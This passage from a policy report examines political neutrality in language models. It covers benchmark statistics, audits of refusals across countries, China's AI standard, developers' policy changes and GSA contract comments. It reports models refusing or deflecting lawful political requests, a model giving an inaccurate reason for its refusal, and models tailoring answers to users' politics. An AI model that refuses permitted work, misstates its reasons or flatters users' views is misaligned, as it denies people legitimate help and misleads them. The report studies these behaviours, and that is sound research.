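Finally, most of these tests define the political centre by American politics. Support for public health insurance sounds left-wing in the United States but hardly partisan in Germany. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on 24 mostly non-American disputes, including Kashmir and the Aegean islands, and all nine leaned the same way on eight of them. Changing the language of the prompt was the most effective of the methods it tried for shifting a model's stance. Even an American agency may therefore find that a model's score in English does not hold in Spanish.

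### Can a model approximate neutrality?

Fisher and colleagues argue that full neutrality is impossible because people disagree about what it is, and because training data, algorithms and users all introduce bias. They propose eight techniques for approximating it, which apply to single answers, to everything one system produces, or to all the models people use. In the last case, models with different leanings could balance each other.

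There is good evidence that approximation works. Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a small open model, on about 1,000 prompts and rewarded answers that were both balanced and helpful. Its Sentiment Consistency rose from 20.9% to 61.5% and its Helpfulness Consistency from 51.6% to 95.1%. Those gains may overstate how well the method works, because many of the training prompts closely resembled the test prompts. But the model's score also rose from 82% to 98% on Anthropic's prompts, which are worded quite differently, and the model moved towards the middle on policy.

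Phan and colleagues tried a simpler approach, adding Anthropic's published instructions on even-handedness to Claude Opus 4.7. The model's Sentiment Consistency rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, but its Helpfulness Consistency fell from 64.3% to 52.4%.

The claim that full neutrality is impossible is harder to test. A score below 100% doesn't prove it, since poor training or an unreliable grader could also explain the shortfall. Better support comes from pairs of tests where no single answer can get the best score on both. For example, Anthropic reports how often a model mentions the opposing view as a sign that it considers counterarguments, while Phan and colleagues lower an answer's score if it loads a requested argument with caveats.

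This also makes it harder to treat neutrality as a matter of degree. If two tests rank Grok and Claude in opposite orders, neither model is simply more neutral than the other. A developer has a stronger claim to progress when its model improves on several different tests at once, as Qwen3-14B did.

### Passing and failing by luck

Even if everyone agreed on the prompts and the grader, a test would still sample only some of a model's possible answers. Suppose an agency requires a model to treat at least 90% of pairs evenly, and a model does so 93% of the time in the long run. On a test of 100 independent pairs, the number it passes, $X$, follows a binomial distribution, and it fails the test if $X$ is 89 or lower:

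$$P(X \le 89) \approx 0.09, \quad X \sim \text{Binomial}(100,\ 0.93)$$

The model would therefore fail roughly one test in ten although it meets the standard.

| Share of pairs the model treats evenly in the long run | Chance of failing with 100 pairs | Chance of failing with 1,000 pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 1% | Almost 0% |
| 93% | 9% | 0.02% |
| 87% | 77% | 99.8% |

Bad models can also pass short tests. A model that treats only 87% of pairs evenly would pass nearly a quarter of the 100-pair tests. Having many agencies makes it more likely that a good model will fail a test. If ten agencies each ran their own 100-pair test, a model that treats 93% of pairs evenly would have a 61% chance of failing at least one.

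A longer test helps less if its questions resemble each other. Phan and colleagues' 1,000 pairs cover only 50 matched subjects, so each subject appears 20 times. If results for the same subject had a correlation of 0.3, the test would be about as precise as one with 150 independent pairs. Extra questions can't correct a biased grader. If the grader wrongly failed an additional 4% of all pairs, the 93% model would score about 89%, and a 1,000-pair test would be more likely to fail it than a 100-pair test.

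These errors matter more when the government doesn't disclose its benchmark, as GSA's March draft would have allowed. A developer that failed could not tell whether its model was biased, the grader was wrong or it had been unlucky, so it wouldn't know what to fix. The government could keep the questions secret and still publish the number of pairs, the pass mark, the scoring rules and the margin of error. A developer that knew it faced 100 pairs and a 90% pass mark could aim for about 95% and accept a 1% risk of failing. Without those numbers, it would have to guess how much safety margin it needed, and it might decide that the easiest way to get it was to decline political requests or hedge.

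## Audits of deployed models: political answers under government rules

Auditors can also ask released models about the politics of many countries and check whether the answers follow what each government lets its people say. China, at least, applies a broad political standard to everything AI developers offer the public, while US agencies have so far imposed one only through their contracts.

### Ten models and ten countries

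In March 2026 the Oversight Board, an independent body set up to review Meta's content decisions, questioned ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. It published the study in July as *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). The Associated Press covered it on 16 July in a story that ABC News published as *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026).

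The Board compared five places that actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) with five that have no laws against it or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). It chose four targets in each place, such as the leader by name or the government as a whole. For each target, it asked for a protest flyer, a satirical limerick, three yes-or-no opinions and two texts about violence. It sent every request five times, in English, from an Australian internet address, with the cloud providers' extra safety filters switched off. It received 13,524 responses.

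On average, the models refused 14% of requests for a flyer or limerick about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones, but the rates varied widely by model. Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash never refused, and GPT-5.2 refused about equally often for both groups (23% and 24%). Claude Sonnet 4 refused 16% of requests about the permissive places and 59% of those about the restrictive ones. The corresponding rates were 1% and 30% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 0% and 30% for Llama 4 Maverick.

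The table shows how many times in five attempts three of the models refused to write a flyer against a named leader.

| Leader | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Donald Trump, United States | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| King Charles III, United Kingdom | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gabriel Boric, Chile | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shigeru Ishiba, Japan | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Lai Ching-te, Taiwan | 4 | 0 | 0 |
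| Recep Tayyip Erdogan, Turkey | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Mohammed bin Salman, Saudi Arabia | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Xi Jinping, China | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| King Vajiralongkorn, Thailand | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| King Sihamoni, Cambodia | Not reported | 5 | 5 |

Speech laws explain only part of the pattern of refusals. Claude refused to criticise the president of Taiwan, where such criticism is legal, as often as it refused to criticise Erdogan. Gemini and Llama criticised Erdogan every time, although Turkey prosecutes people for insulting him. The number of countries is also small. The Board estimates that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive group, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.8 to 27.

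Some refusals included reasons. Gemini 3 Pro mentioned Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes replied that it did not write protest material about any political leader, but it had written all five flyers against Trump. The Board warns that a model's account of its own behaviour is not reliable evidence of what caused it.

On the opinion questions, by contrast, models refused at the same rate, 41%, for both groups of countries. Gemini 3 Flash, which wrote every flyer, was among the most reluctant to give an opinion, and the Board thinks its developer probably tuned it to avoid accusations of bias. When models did answer, they were more likely to say that users should support the permissive governments, but also more likely to say that there were no good reasons to protest against the restrictive ones. The models' reasoning mentioned risk in 57% of those answers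 about restrictive governments and 12% of those about permissive ones, so some models apparently treated a question about whether a protest was justified as one about whether it was safe.

### From "core socialist values" to a pass mark

China's Interim Measures on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4, quoted in Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content "harming the nation's image" or "undermining national unity and social stability". These phrases are at least as vague as "neutral, nonpartisan tools", but a developer can't avoid the requirements by declining government contracts. A service that could shape public opinion must pass a security assessment and register before release, as 238 services did in 2024. The Cyberspace Administration of China can fine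 or shut down companies that don't comply.

Officials then turned the duty into tests. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated an early version, which includes question banks and a keyword library. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, came into force that November and lists 31 risks. Eight of these risks, including incitement to subvert state power and harm to the national image, concern socialist values. Others cover discrimination, commercial violations and personal rights.

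| What the test checks | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whether answers are free of all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% |
| Whether the model refuses questions it should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Whether the model answers questions it should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

The last row covers over-refusal. A model may refuse no more than 15 of 300 sampled harmless questions. The bank of harmless questions must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a developer can't pass by training its model to avoid China altogether. The standard also calls for at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, and bars training data from any source where more than 5% of the sampled content is illegal or "unhealthy".

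Developers therefore know the number of questions and the pass marks, whereas the benchmarks in GSA's March draft would have been secret. But the standard doesn't specify which questions belong in which bank, so someone still has to decide whether a request to criticise a city government is harmless or harms the national image. DeepSeek, Baidu and Alibaba were among the organisations that helped draft the standard, so some developers may understand it better than they could from the text alone. The standard's translators at CSET doubt that officials can enforce its stricter parts, given how fast Chinese companies release new models.

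### What audits of Chinese models found

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones from 2023 and 2025, repeating each question in up to 100 conversations. When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of them, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the American models refused more than 3%. The Chinese models also gave more answers that were completely wrong. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons.

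Pan and Xu then considered explanations other than regulation. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that the Chinese models were not simply weaker. Switching to English did not remove most of the refusals, which suggests that Chinese-language training data was not the whole explanation. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model from before the 2023 measures, refused least. This is the closest the audit comes to a before-and-after comparison, but it rests on one model, which came out of a university and may have been more open for that reason.

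A newer experiment isolates the effect of naming China. For *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, non-violent political activity. They changed only the city names and the word for the government, so the same petition could concern Beijing, Washington or an invented town. They tested four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) and four American ones (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash).

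| Share of English requests refused | China | Foreign democracy | Invented place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Kimi, for example, gave a practical plan to a user organising a petition in a Canadian city, but declined to give one for a Chinese city and pointed to official channels instead. The American models also refused more often when the request concerned China, so Chinese law can apparently be associated with refusals even in models whose developers don't need Beijing's approval to sell them in the United States.

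Earlier research on Chinese social media found that censors tolerated much criticism and concentrated on posts that could bring people together to act. The Chinese models partly follow that pattern. Across all three kinds of place, they refused 60% of requests to organise people, including more than half of those in support of the government, and 33% of requests that only expressed an opinion. But they also refused 42% of requests that merely criticised a government, even though they could usually tell criticism from organising. When Liu and colleagues asked the models to classify such requests instead of fulfilling them, the three that always cooperated labelled 95% of them as not involving organising.

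The clearest sign of over-compliance is in the column for foreign democracies, where the Chinese models refused about a quarter of requests such as help with a lawful petition in Washington, while the American models refused none. Such a petition does not obviously threaten China's social stability. These refusals don't prove that the Chinese models would fail the national standard's 5% limit, because the bank of harmless questions doesn't have to include requests like these.

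The Chinese models were also more evasive in Chinese than in English. In preliminary results, they deflected 23% of the political requests in Chinese, for instance by recommending official channels or giving heavily qualified help, compared with 2% in English. The gap in refusal rates between requests about China and requests about foreign countries fell from about 62 percentage points in English to about 20 in Chinese. Economic theory predicts something similar, since a developer that can be penalised for refusing has a reason to hedge instead. The Chinese standard limits refusals, but it applies to every language a service supports, and the experiment cannot show that the limit caused the evasion. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found similar behaviour before the standard took effect. When asked in Chinese about 646 sensitive topics, DeepSeek-R1 seldom refused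 outright but often left out or recast sensitive content.

One of Liu and colleagues' tests was inconclusive. They compared harmful political requests, such as help with manipulating an election, with equally harmful non-political requests. The gap between Chinese and American models' refusal rates was 18 points wider for the political requests. However, when the researchers reassigned the "Chinese" and "American" labels in every possible way, about a quarter of the arrangements produced a difference at least that large. The difference also disappeared when they excluded GPT-4o and Gemini. The evidence that Chinese models are politically restrictive therefore comes mainly from how they respond when the same request names China, not from their overall refusal rates.

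Some of these restrictions are built into the models, not only into filters on the developers' websites. The Oversight Board accessed DeepSeek's models through an outside cloud service with the extra filters off, and DeepSeek-V3 still gave the pro-government answer all 60 times it offered an opinion about China. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research showing that DeepSeek-R1's restrictions also carried over to smaller models trained on its answers. A company abroad that builds a product on such a model could pass on the restrictions without knowing it.

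### India's advisory and Google's election answers

India's government used a less formal method. In February 2024 a user asked Google's Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, and Gemini replied that some experts had described his policies as fascist. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, an information technology minister, publicly accused Google of breaking Indian law. On 1 March his ministry issued an advisory telling platforms that their AI models must not permit bias or discrimination or threaten the integrity of elections. It also told them to get explicit government permission before offering untested or unreliable models to Indian users.

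Start-ups and investors objected, and Chandrasekhar said the permission requirement was meant for large platforms. On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with a version that dropped the requirement but kept the wording on bias and elections. The ministry also told companies to label models that might be unreliable. Neither version defined bias, and lawyers doubted that an advisory could bind anyone.

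Three days before the revision, Google announced that it was restricting the election questions Gemini would answer in India. Gemini then responded to many questions about parties and candidates by suggesting a Google search. The policy predated the advisory. Google had announced similar limits in December 2023, before the 2024 American election and the dispute over Modi, and it applied them in other countries too. But the advisory may have encouraged Google to over-comply by acting sooner or more strictly in India, since its demand was vague and refusing was safer than giving an answer that could be biased.

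### One refusal, four possible causes

Any of four causes could have produced Llama 4 Maverick's refusal to write a flyer against King Sihamoni. The law could be responsible, since Cambodia punishes insults to the king and Meta tells its users to obey local laws. The training data could also be responsible, because people who risk prison publish little criticism for a model to learn from. Meta may have trained the model to avoid endangering users, which made it more likely to refuse requests about protests in repressive countries. Or a company may want to keep its business in a country.

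The cause of a refusal could decide whether it is lawful in the United States, because the FTC's draft covers only deliberate steering. A developer that secretly trained its model to respect Thailand's monarchy might be deceiving American users. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) contrasts the FTC's speculative premise about AI companies with the real problem the Board documented. But the Board's evidence alone could not support a deception case, because it doesn't show what any developer intended.

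Careful design can rule out some explanations for why Chinese models refuse so broadly. Liu and colleagues used invented towns to show that the models were not reacting only to place names, and a classification task to show that the models could interpret the requests. Three explanations remain: developers' caution about uncertain rules, safety training that also affects political answers, and the make-up of the training data.

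The last of these can operate without any order to a developer. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found Chinese state media in training data. They also found that commercial models described China's leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English. In an example from ABC News, ChatGPT answered in English that China is not generally considered a democracy, but in Chinese it answered that this depends on the definition. Fortune (2026) notes that neither this research nor the Board's shows that Beijing deliberately manipulated American models.

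Language can affect refusals just as strongly. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) cites a study by Urman and Makhortykh in which Google's chatbot refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but only 19% in English. A refusal may also reflect a lack of knowledge. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), an audit of 14 models in six languages, counted some answers as refusals when the model only said it did not know the politician.

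In 2026 the Oversight Board sent freedom-of-information requests to 16 government agencies: six in Brazil, four each in India and the United Kingdom, and one each in Germany and South Africa. It asked whether the agencies had sought users' prompts or models' responses, or had asked AI companies to make models produce or withhold particular information or opinions. *Government Influence on AI Chatbots is a Black Box. That Must Change* (Asare-Kyei, 2026) reports that none of the agencies supplied what the Board had requested.

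| Agency | Response |
| --- | --- |
| All six in Brazil, the one in Germany, three in India, and Britain's Home Office and Ofcom | No such information or no relevant policy |
| India's Election Commission | Refused, citing trade secrets and commercial confidence, and refused again on appeal |
| London's Metropolitan Police | No relevant policy, and would not confirm or deny holding the other information |
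| UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Too costly to answer, then no reply to a narrower request |
| South Africa's communications department | No formal response |

The Indian ministry that issued the 2024 advisory was among those that reported having no information or policy. It may not have counted a general advisory as a request to an AI company, but its reply shows that such answers are weak evidence that no pressure existed. The Election Commission cited an exemption for trade secrets, which suggests that it may hold correspondence with companies, though it could have done so as a precaution. The Board sent no requests to American agencies.

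### American models before and after July 2025

It is unclear whether anyone has tested the effect of Executive Order 14319 by asking the same political questions of American models from before and after it. Existing results allow only rough comparisons. GPT-5.5 averages about 57% on Phan and colleagues' two tests, between GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models that predate the order, so these scores show no clear change. The lower bias that OpenAI measured in GPT-5 is also weak evidence, because GPT-5 came out only two weeks after the order, too soon for the order to have much influence on its training.

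Timoneda tested six AI systems in 7,500 conversations. In each one, a scripted user revealed a randomly assigned political identity through small talk, asked a political question and then pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, OpenAI's system agreed with whoever was asking, while Google's Gemma refused everyone. Claude took a position with strongly conservative users 35% of the time and almost never with anyone else. An auditor who reveals no political identity to the model would miss these differences.

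Timoneda also compared Grok 3, which xAI released before the order, with Grok 4.3, which came after it. Grok 3 adapted its answers on abortion to both liberal and conservative users, while Grok 4.3 adapted them only to conservatives. The average position stayed about the same, so a single left-right score would not have revealed the change. This fits the prediction that developers expecting one-sided enforcement will move in one direction. But Timoneda questioned the two versions in February and July 2026, not around the date of the order, and xAI could have made the change for its own reasons or unintentionally. Running the same test on successive models from Mistral, a French company with less reason to care about American federal contracts, would show whether such shifts also happen without the order.

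## Company records: what developers changed and the reasons they gave

An audit can show that a model's political answers have changed, but rarely why. Developers' announcements give dates and reasons, though companies write about political bias knowing that officials will also read what they say. OpenAI and Anthropic, which have published detailed records, both had policies on political balance well before President Trump signed Executive Order 14319 on 23 July 2025. Over the following year, they mostly added testing and publicity.

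| Date | Developer | What it did | Reason it gave | Before or after the order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2024 | Anthropic | Began training Claude on traits that include political balance | People should form their own views | Before |
| May 2024 | OpenAI | Told its models to "assume an objective point of view" | To set defaults for when aims conflict | Before |
| January 2025 | OpenAI | Deleted the phrase "politically unbiased by default" from a policy paper | To "streamline" the paper | Before |
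| February 2025 | OpenAI | Expanded its rules on objectivity | Outside feedback and research | Before |
| February 2025 | Anthropic | Began reporting political-bias tests of new models | Commitment to even-handedness | Before |
| April 2025 | Meta | Released Llama 4, which refused fewer political questions | Leading models had leaned left | Before |
| 15 July 2025 | OpenAI | Announced that it was developing new bias tests | Older tests did not reflect ordinary use | Before |
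| August 2025 | Meta | Appointed a conservative activist as an adviser on bias | Part of a legal settlement | After |
| 9 October 2025 | OpenAI | Published its new tests and results | Users' trust | After |
| 13 November 2025 | Anthropic | Published an automated test and updated Claude's system prompt | Trust across the political spectrum | After |
| 24 April 2026 | Anthropic | Announced a review by outside groups | Coming elections | After |

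### Policies that came before the order

OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how its models should behave. OpenAI already told models to be objective and not to "try to change anyone's mind" in the first version, from May 2024. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) introduced a longer version on 12 February 2025, under which models should not steer users with an agenda and no idea is inherently off limits. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists objectivity among the user-level rules, which a user can override. A model that followed the Spec would describe both sides of the minimum-wage debate by default but write a one-sided essay on request. The July 2025 order made a similar exception for judgments that the user prompts.

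Political pressure could have caused the changes that came before the order, though the order itself could not. Elon Musk and David Sacks, whom Trump chose as his AI adviser, had accused chatbots of censoring conservatives, and Sacks had called ChatGPT "programmed to be woke". The American Bazaar suggests that these criticisms may have contributed to the February changes. OpenAI credited outside feedback and its own research, including pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. It admitted that the studies did not yet reflect a broad range of views.

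A month earlier, OpenAI had cut a line from its economic policy paper saying that models "should aim to be politically unbiased by default", according to a TechCrunch report relayed in Xinhua's *OpenAI revises policy doc to remove reference to "politically unbiased" AI* (2025). Trump was to take office a week later. OpenAI said that other documents, including the Model Spec, covered objectivity. Its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, told The Information that the company tries to build neutral systems "but there's a subjective nature to that". *Star-Spangled AI*, a commentary by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes part of the same paper as an attempt to woo the incoming administration with conservative-friendly language. If that was the aim, it is unclear why OpenAI would delete a commitment to neutrality, unless it thought the commitment too hard to keep.

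Since early 2024, Anthropic has trained Claude on written character traits, one of which is to respect "traditional values and institutions alongside more progressive viewpoints". Another discourages rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views". A model that took this second trait literally might refuse to write a forceful essay on the minimum wage. Under guidelines that Anthropic published in November 2025, Claude should make the best case for most viewpoints if a user asks, so a model that followed them would write the essay. If Claude's behaviour changed along with the documents, it became more willing to write political content.

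Meta and xAI also acted before the order. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said that leading models had historically leaned left because of the training data available online, and reported that Llama's refusal rate on debated political and social topics had fallen from 7% to below 2%. xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts in May 2025, after Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. In early July, xAI instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. It withdrew the instruction within days, after Grok posted antisemitic messages. Public embarrassment explains xAI's reversals better than any federal rule does.

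It is unclear whether Google or Microsoft has changed how its models handle American politics because of the order. Google's limits on election questions date from 2023.

### What changed after July 2025

Eight days before Trump signed the order, OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* (2025) announced that the company was developing new tests for political bias. OpenAI had also spent several months holding feedback sessions with users and civil society groups from across the political spectrum. When it published the test results in October, OpenAI described them as the culmination of a months-long effort and said that ChatGPT is useful for learning only if people trust it to be objective. The work began before the order was signed, though the order may have affected when OpenAI published the tests and how it presented them.

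OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record four updates to the Model Spec between the order and August 2026, mainly about AI agents, mental health, teenagers and questions based on false premises. OpenAI gives neither the order nor federal purchasing as a reason for any of them. The December 2025 update, which was mainly about teenagers, came a week after the White House budget office issued M-26-04, its guidance on the order. The notes are short and may leave out small edits, but OpenAI publishes the Spec's full text and a change log, so a researcher could compare the versions line by line.

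OpenAI promises in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) never to use system messages to "intentionally compromise objectivity" in its own products, such as ChatGPT. The promise resembles the order's ban on intentionally encoding ideology, though it is unclear whether the order influenced it. The promise also gives the FTC a much more specific claim to test than a slogan like "Meet your thinking partner".

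Outside pressure is easier to see at Anthropic. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2025), rejected claims that the company's models were uniquely biased. He cited a study by the conservative Manhattan Institute in which Claude was less biased than most major competitors' models, and noted that former Trump officials sat on an Anthropic advisory council. He also warned that developers never fully control their models' outputs and that critics can cherry-pick answers to make any model look slanted. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* attributes the statement to Sacks's public accusation that Anthropic was producing "woke AI". Amodei mentioned only a recent rise in inaccurate claims about the company.

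Three weeks later Anthropic published its automated test. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) notes that the White House budget office was due to issue its guidance by 20 November, a week after the post. Fortune (2025) placed the post in the context of the administration's campaign against "woke AI". That context probably helps explain the timing and the publicity, but not why Anthropic measured bias, because it had been doing so by hand since February.

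The updated system prompt applied to Anthropic's own chatbot. Companies that build products on Claude can configure it to reflect their own values, within Anthropic's usage policy. A federal contractor that builds on Claude may therefore get the political balance that Anthropic trained into the model but not the system prompt's extra instructions, unless it writes similar ones itself. Anthropic and other developers also sell separate government versions of their models, but it is unclear whether any developer trains these versions to answer political questions differently.

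By April 2026, Trump had ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and the company was challenging the order in court, but it continued its work on neutrality. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes political-bias tests before every model launch and a wider review of how Claude handles free expression. The reviewers included the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, and The Future of Free Speech at Vanderbilt University. Anthropic presented the tests and review as preparation for the midterms and other elections.

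### What contractors asked GSA to change

Trade groups told GSA how its clause would affect companies that sell to the government, few of which train their own models. The Coalition for Government Procurement's *Comments on proposed AI Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* asked GSA to delete the neutrality terms in the March 2026 draft or replace them with objective, published standards. The Coalition feared that an agency could use a good-faith dispute about ideology as a pretext to leave a contract early and charge the contractor for the move. It also predicted that fewer companies would bid, which it called a "chilling effect".

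In its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement called the phrase "neutral, nonpartisan" subjective and untestable. It also objected that a contractor could configure a model correctly and still be liable for a political lean in the underlying model, so it wanted liability to depend on what the contractor did or failed to do.

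*Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026), from ACT, a trade group for small and medium-sized technology companies, focused on the secret tests. ACT accepted that the government had a reason to hide the exact questions, since developers could otherwise build models just to pass them. It asked that the government give a general description of the tests when the parties sign the contract, and that this description stay fixed afterwards. Without one, ACT expected companies to charge more to cover the risk, and small firms without large legal departments to suffer most.

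ACT also overstated the problem when it argued that nearly every model would break the June draft because every developer intentionally selects training data. GSA's draft allowed developers to select data as long as they didn't intentionally embed ideological judgments by doing so. ACT had a stronger point about open-weight models, which small companies often adapt because they can't afford to train their own. These companies can't check why the original developer chose its data, so they can't easily show that nobody intentionally embedded an ideology.

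The trade groups had many objections unrelated to politics. In August the Coalition made only a handful of comments on the Unbiased AI Principles, but nine numbered comments on data ownership and protection alone. It feared, for example, that the government would own any output drawn from a contractor's private documents.

| Objection | Type | GSA's June draft | GSA's final clause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
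| "Neutral" is too subjective to test | Neutrality | Kept the duty but dropped the DEI example | No express duty, though tests for "unsolicited ideological content" remain |
| No one can guarantee a model's truthfulness or neutrality | Neutrality | Stricter: contractors must "ensure" compliance | "Reasonable efforts" on accuracy and objectivity |
| The cost of removing a model has no limit | Neutrality | Each contracting officer sets a cap | Cap of 25% of the order |
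| The government can hide its tests | Neutrality | Disclosure only if the government relies on a test to act against a contractor | Unclear |
| The clause covers too many products | Scope | Exempted common commercial products and incidental uses | Covers office tools if the LLM is a material feature and handles government data |
| The government could claim contractors' own technology | Data and licensing | Contractors keep training data and model weights they developed independently | Unclear |

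ACT thanked GSA for the June changes on scope and ownership. GSA made its main concessions on neutrality later, in the final clause. The Coalition had asked in August for "commercially reasonable efforts" instead of an absolute duty, and GSA adopted "reasonable efforts" the following month. The Coalition's request may have influenced GSA, but GSA had used similar wording in March, and Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia had also objected to the June draft. It is unclear how much of Microsoft's objection concerned political neutrality, or whether OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI filed comments of their own.

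The filings also suggest that a contract clause may not affect the developer at all. According to the Coalition, the major model providers offer standard terms that customers can't negotiate and don't certify compliance for individual contracts. An integrator that promised neutrality would bear the risk, while the company that trained the model would have little reason to change anything. The Coalition proposed that GSA negotiate terms directly with the leading developers and give contractors a list of accepted companies. That would save contractors trouble but give GSA much more influence over the developers.

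### What AI staff have said

It is unclear whether anyone has surveyed AI developers' employees about avoiding topics, dropping fairness work or adding political tests because of government policy, so there is no known figure for how common each of these is. OpenAI's pilot studies don't provide one, because their roughly 1,000 participants reviewed models' behaviour rather than describing their own decisions at work.

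In March 2025 the National Institute of Standards and Technology reportedly sent researchers who worked with its AI Safety Institute a new agreement that no longer mentioned AI fairness and made reducing ideological bias a priority. The agreement came four months before the order and covered research partnerships rather than commercial products. It is evidence of what officials wanted, but it doesn't show what any developer did.

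Researchers should have plenty of people to survey. OpenAI reports that dozens of employees have written parts of the Model Spec and that many more comment on it, including staff in its legal, policy and global affairs teams. A useful survey would choose people at random from such teams at several companies and ask them about particular decisions. Leaks and volunteer interviews can prove that something happened once, but the people who come forward are likely to be those who object most.

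### Fear of sanctions, contracts and customers

Fear of a formal penalty explains little of what developers did in 2025. When OpenAI and Anthropic published their tests that autumn, the White House budget office had not yet told agencies what to put in their contracts, and the FTC did not propose its policy until the following July. Informal pressure better explains some of what they published. In his statement, Amodei was clearly responding to political attacks, and Anthropic probably considered those attacks when it planned its November announcement.

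Anthropic may also have wanted federal contracts, but the direct revenue was small. Amodei cited a two-year, $200 million defence agreement and an offer of Claude to agencies for $1. If spread evenly, the agreement was worth about $100 million a year, or 1.4% of Anthropic's annualised revenue of $7 billion at the time. Government approval may have been worth more than the contracts, judging by how many businesses grew nervous about Anthropic after the administration turned against it in 2026.

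The desire to keep customers fits the dates best as an explanation, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all began work on political balance before any federal rule existed. Stanford GSB reported in May 2025 that more users trusted models told to be neutral, which gave a company good reason to act if it wanted to keep conservative customers without losing liberal ones. The early dates are stronger evidence than the stated reasons, because a developer would probably cite users' trust even if it had acted out of fear of the White House.

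Anthropic also seems to have had motives besides contracts, since it continued its neutrality work in 2026 after Trump had told agencies to drop its products. It may have hoped to win that business back, but it does not simply adopt whatever policy officials want. The ban arose from a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, in which the company refused the Pentagon's terms at great commercial risk. Political balance was an easier request because Anthropic already favoured it.

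These motives are hard to separate inside a company. OpenAI lists three goals for the Model Spec: helping users, preventing serious harm, and maintaining its "license to operate." If its staff made the Spec more neutral partly to keep politicians of both parties content, they would have been following company policy, and they would not have needed to mention the order in any internal document.

A developer's motive also doesn't determine whether a change made the model worse. A developer could improve its model by fixing a real imbalance out of fear of the White House, or worsen it by making it evasive to please customers. Most of the changes on record are towards answering more. Meta reduced refusals, OpenAI counts unjustified ones as bias, and OpenAI's March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant cut unnecessary caveats in response to user feedback. These changes don't rule out a subtler chilling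 effect, in which a model still answers every question but leaves out a finding that might annoy officials. Companies don't announce such changes, so only repeated tests of successive models or testimony from the people who trained them could reveal one.

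## Enforcement designs compared

Officials can enforce the same neutrality requirement by asking for documents, setting a test, judging complaints one at a time or letting each user pick a viewpoint. The table gives rough ratings for seven designs. A design is open to partisan use if an official could favour one side without anyone being able to prove it.

| Design | Predictable for the developer? | Easy to game? | Open to partisan use? | Cost to small developers |
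| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure only | Yes | Fairly | Little | Low |
| Duty to follow a process | Mostly | Yes | Little | Moderate |
| Pass mark on a published test | Yes | Yes | Some, but in the open | Low to moderate |
| Pass mark on an undisclosed test | No | No | Very | Moderate |
| An official's judgment, case by case | Least of all | No | Most of all | High if a dispute arises |
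| Auditor or mixed-party panel | Partly | Not very | Less, if both sides must agree | Highest |
| User-selected viewpoints | Yes | Fairly | Little | Low |

### Disclosure and process duties

Under a disclosure rule, a developer publishes facts about its model and customers judge those facts for themselves. The budget office's M-26-04 mostly works this way, and BCLP reads the FTC's draft as asking companies to disclose steering, not to stop it. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation want the FTC to withdraw that draft, but they suggest two narrower disclosure rules that courts might accept. One would require standardised model cards, which they compare to nutrition labels. The other would require developers to publish their system prompts, which 89% of participants in a 2026 study supported to some degree.

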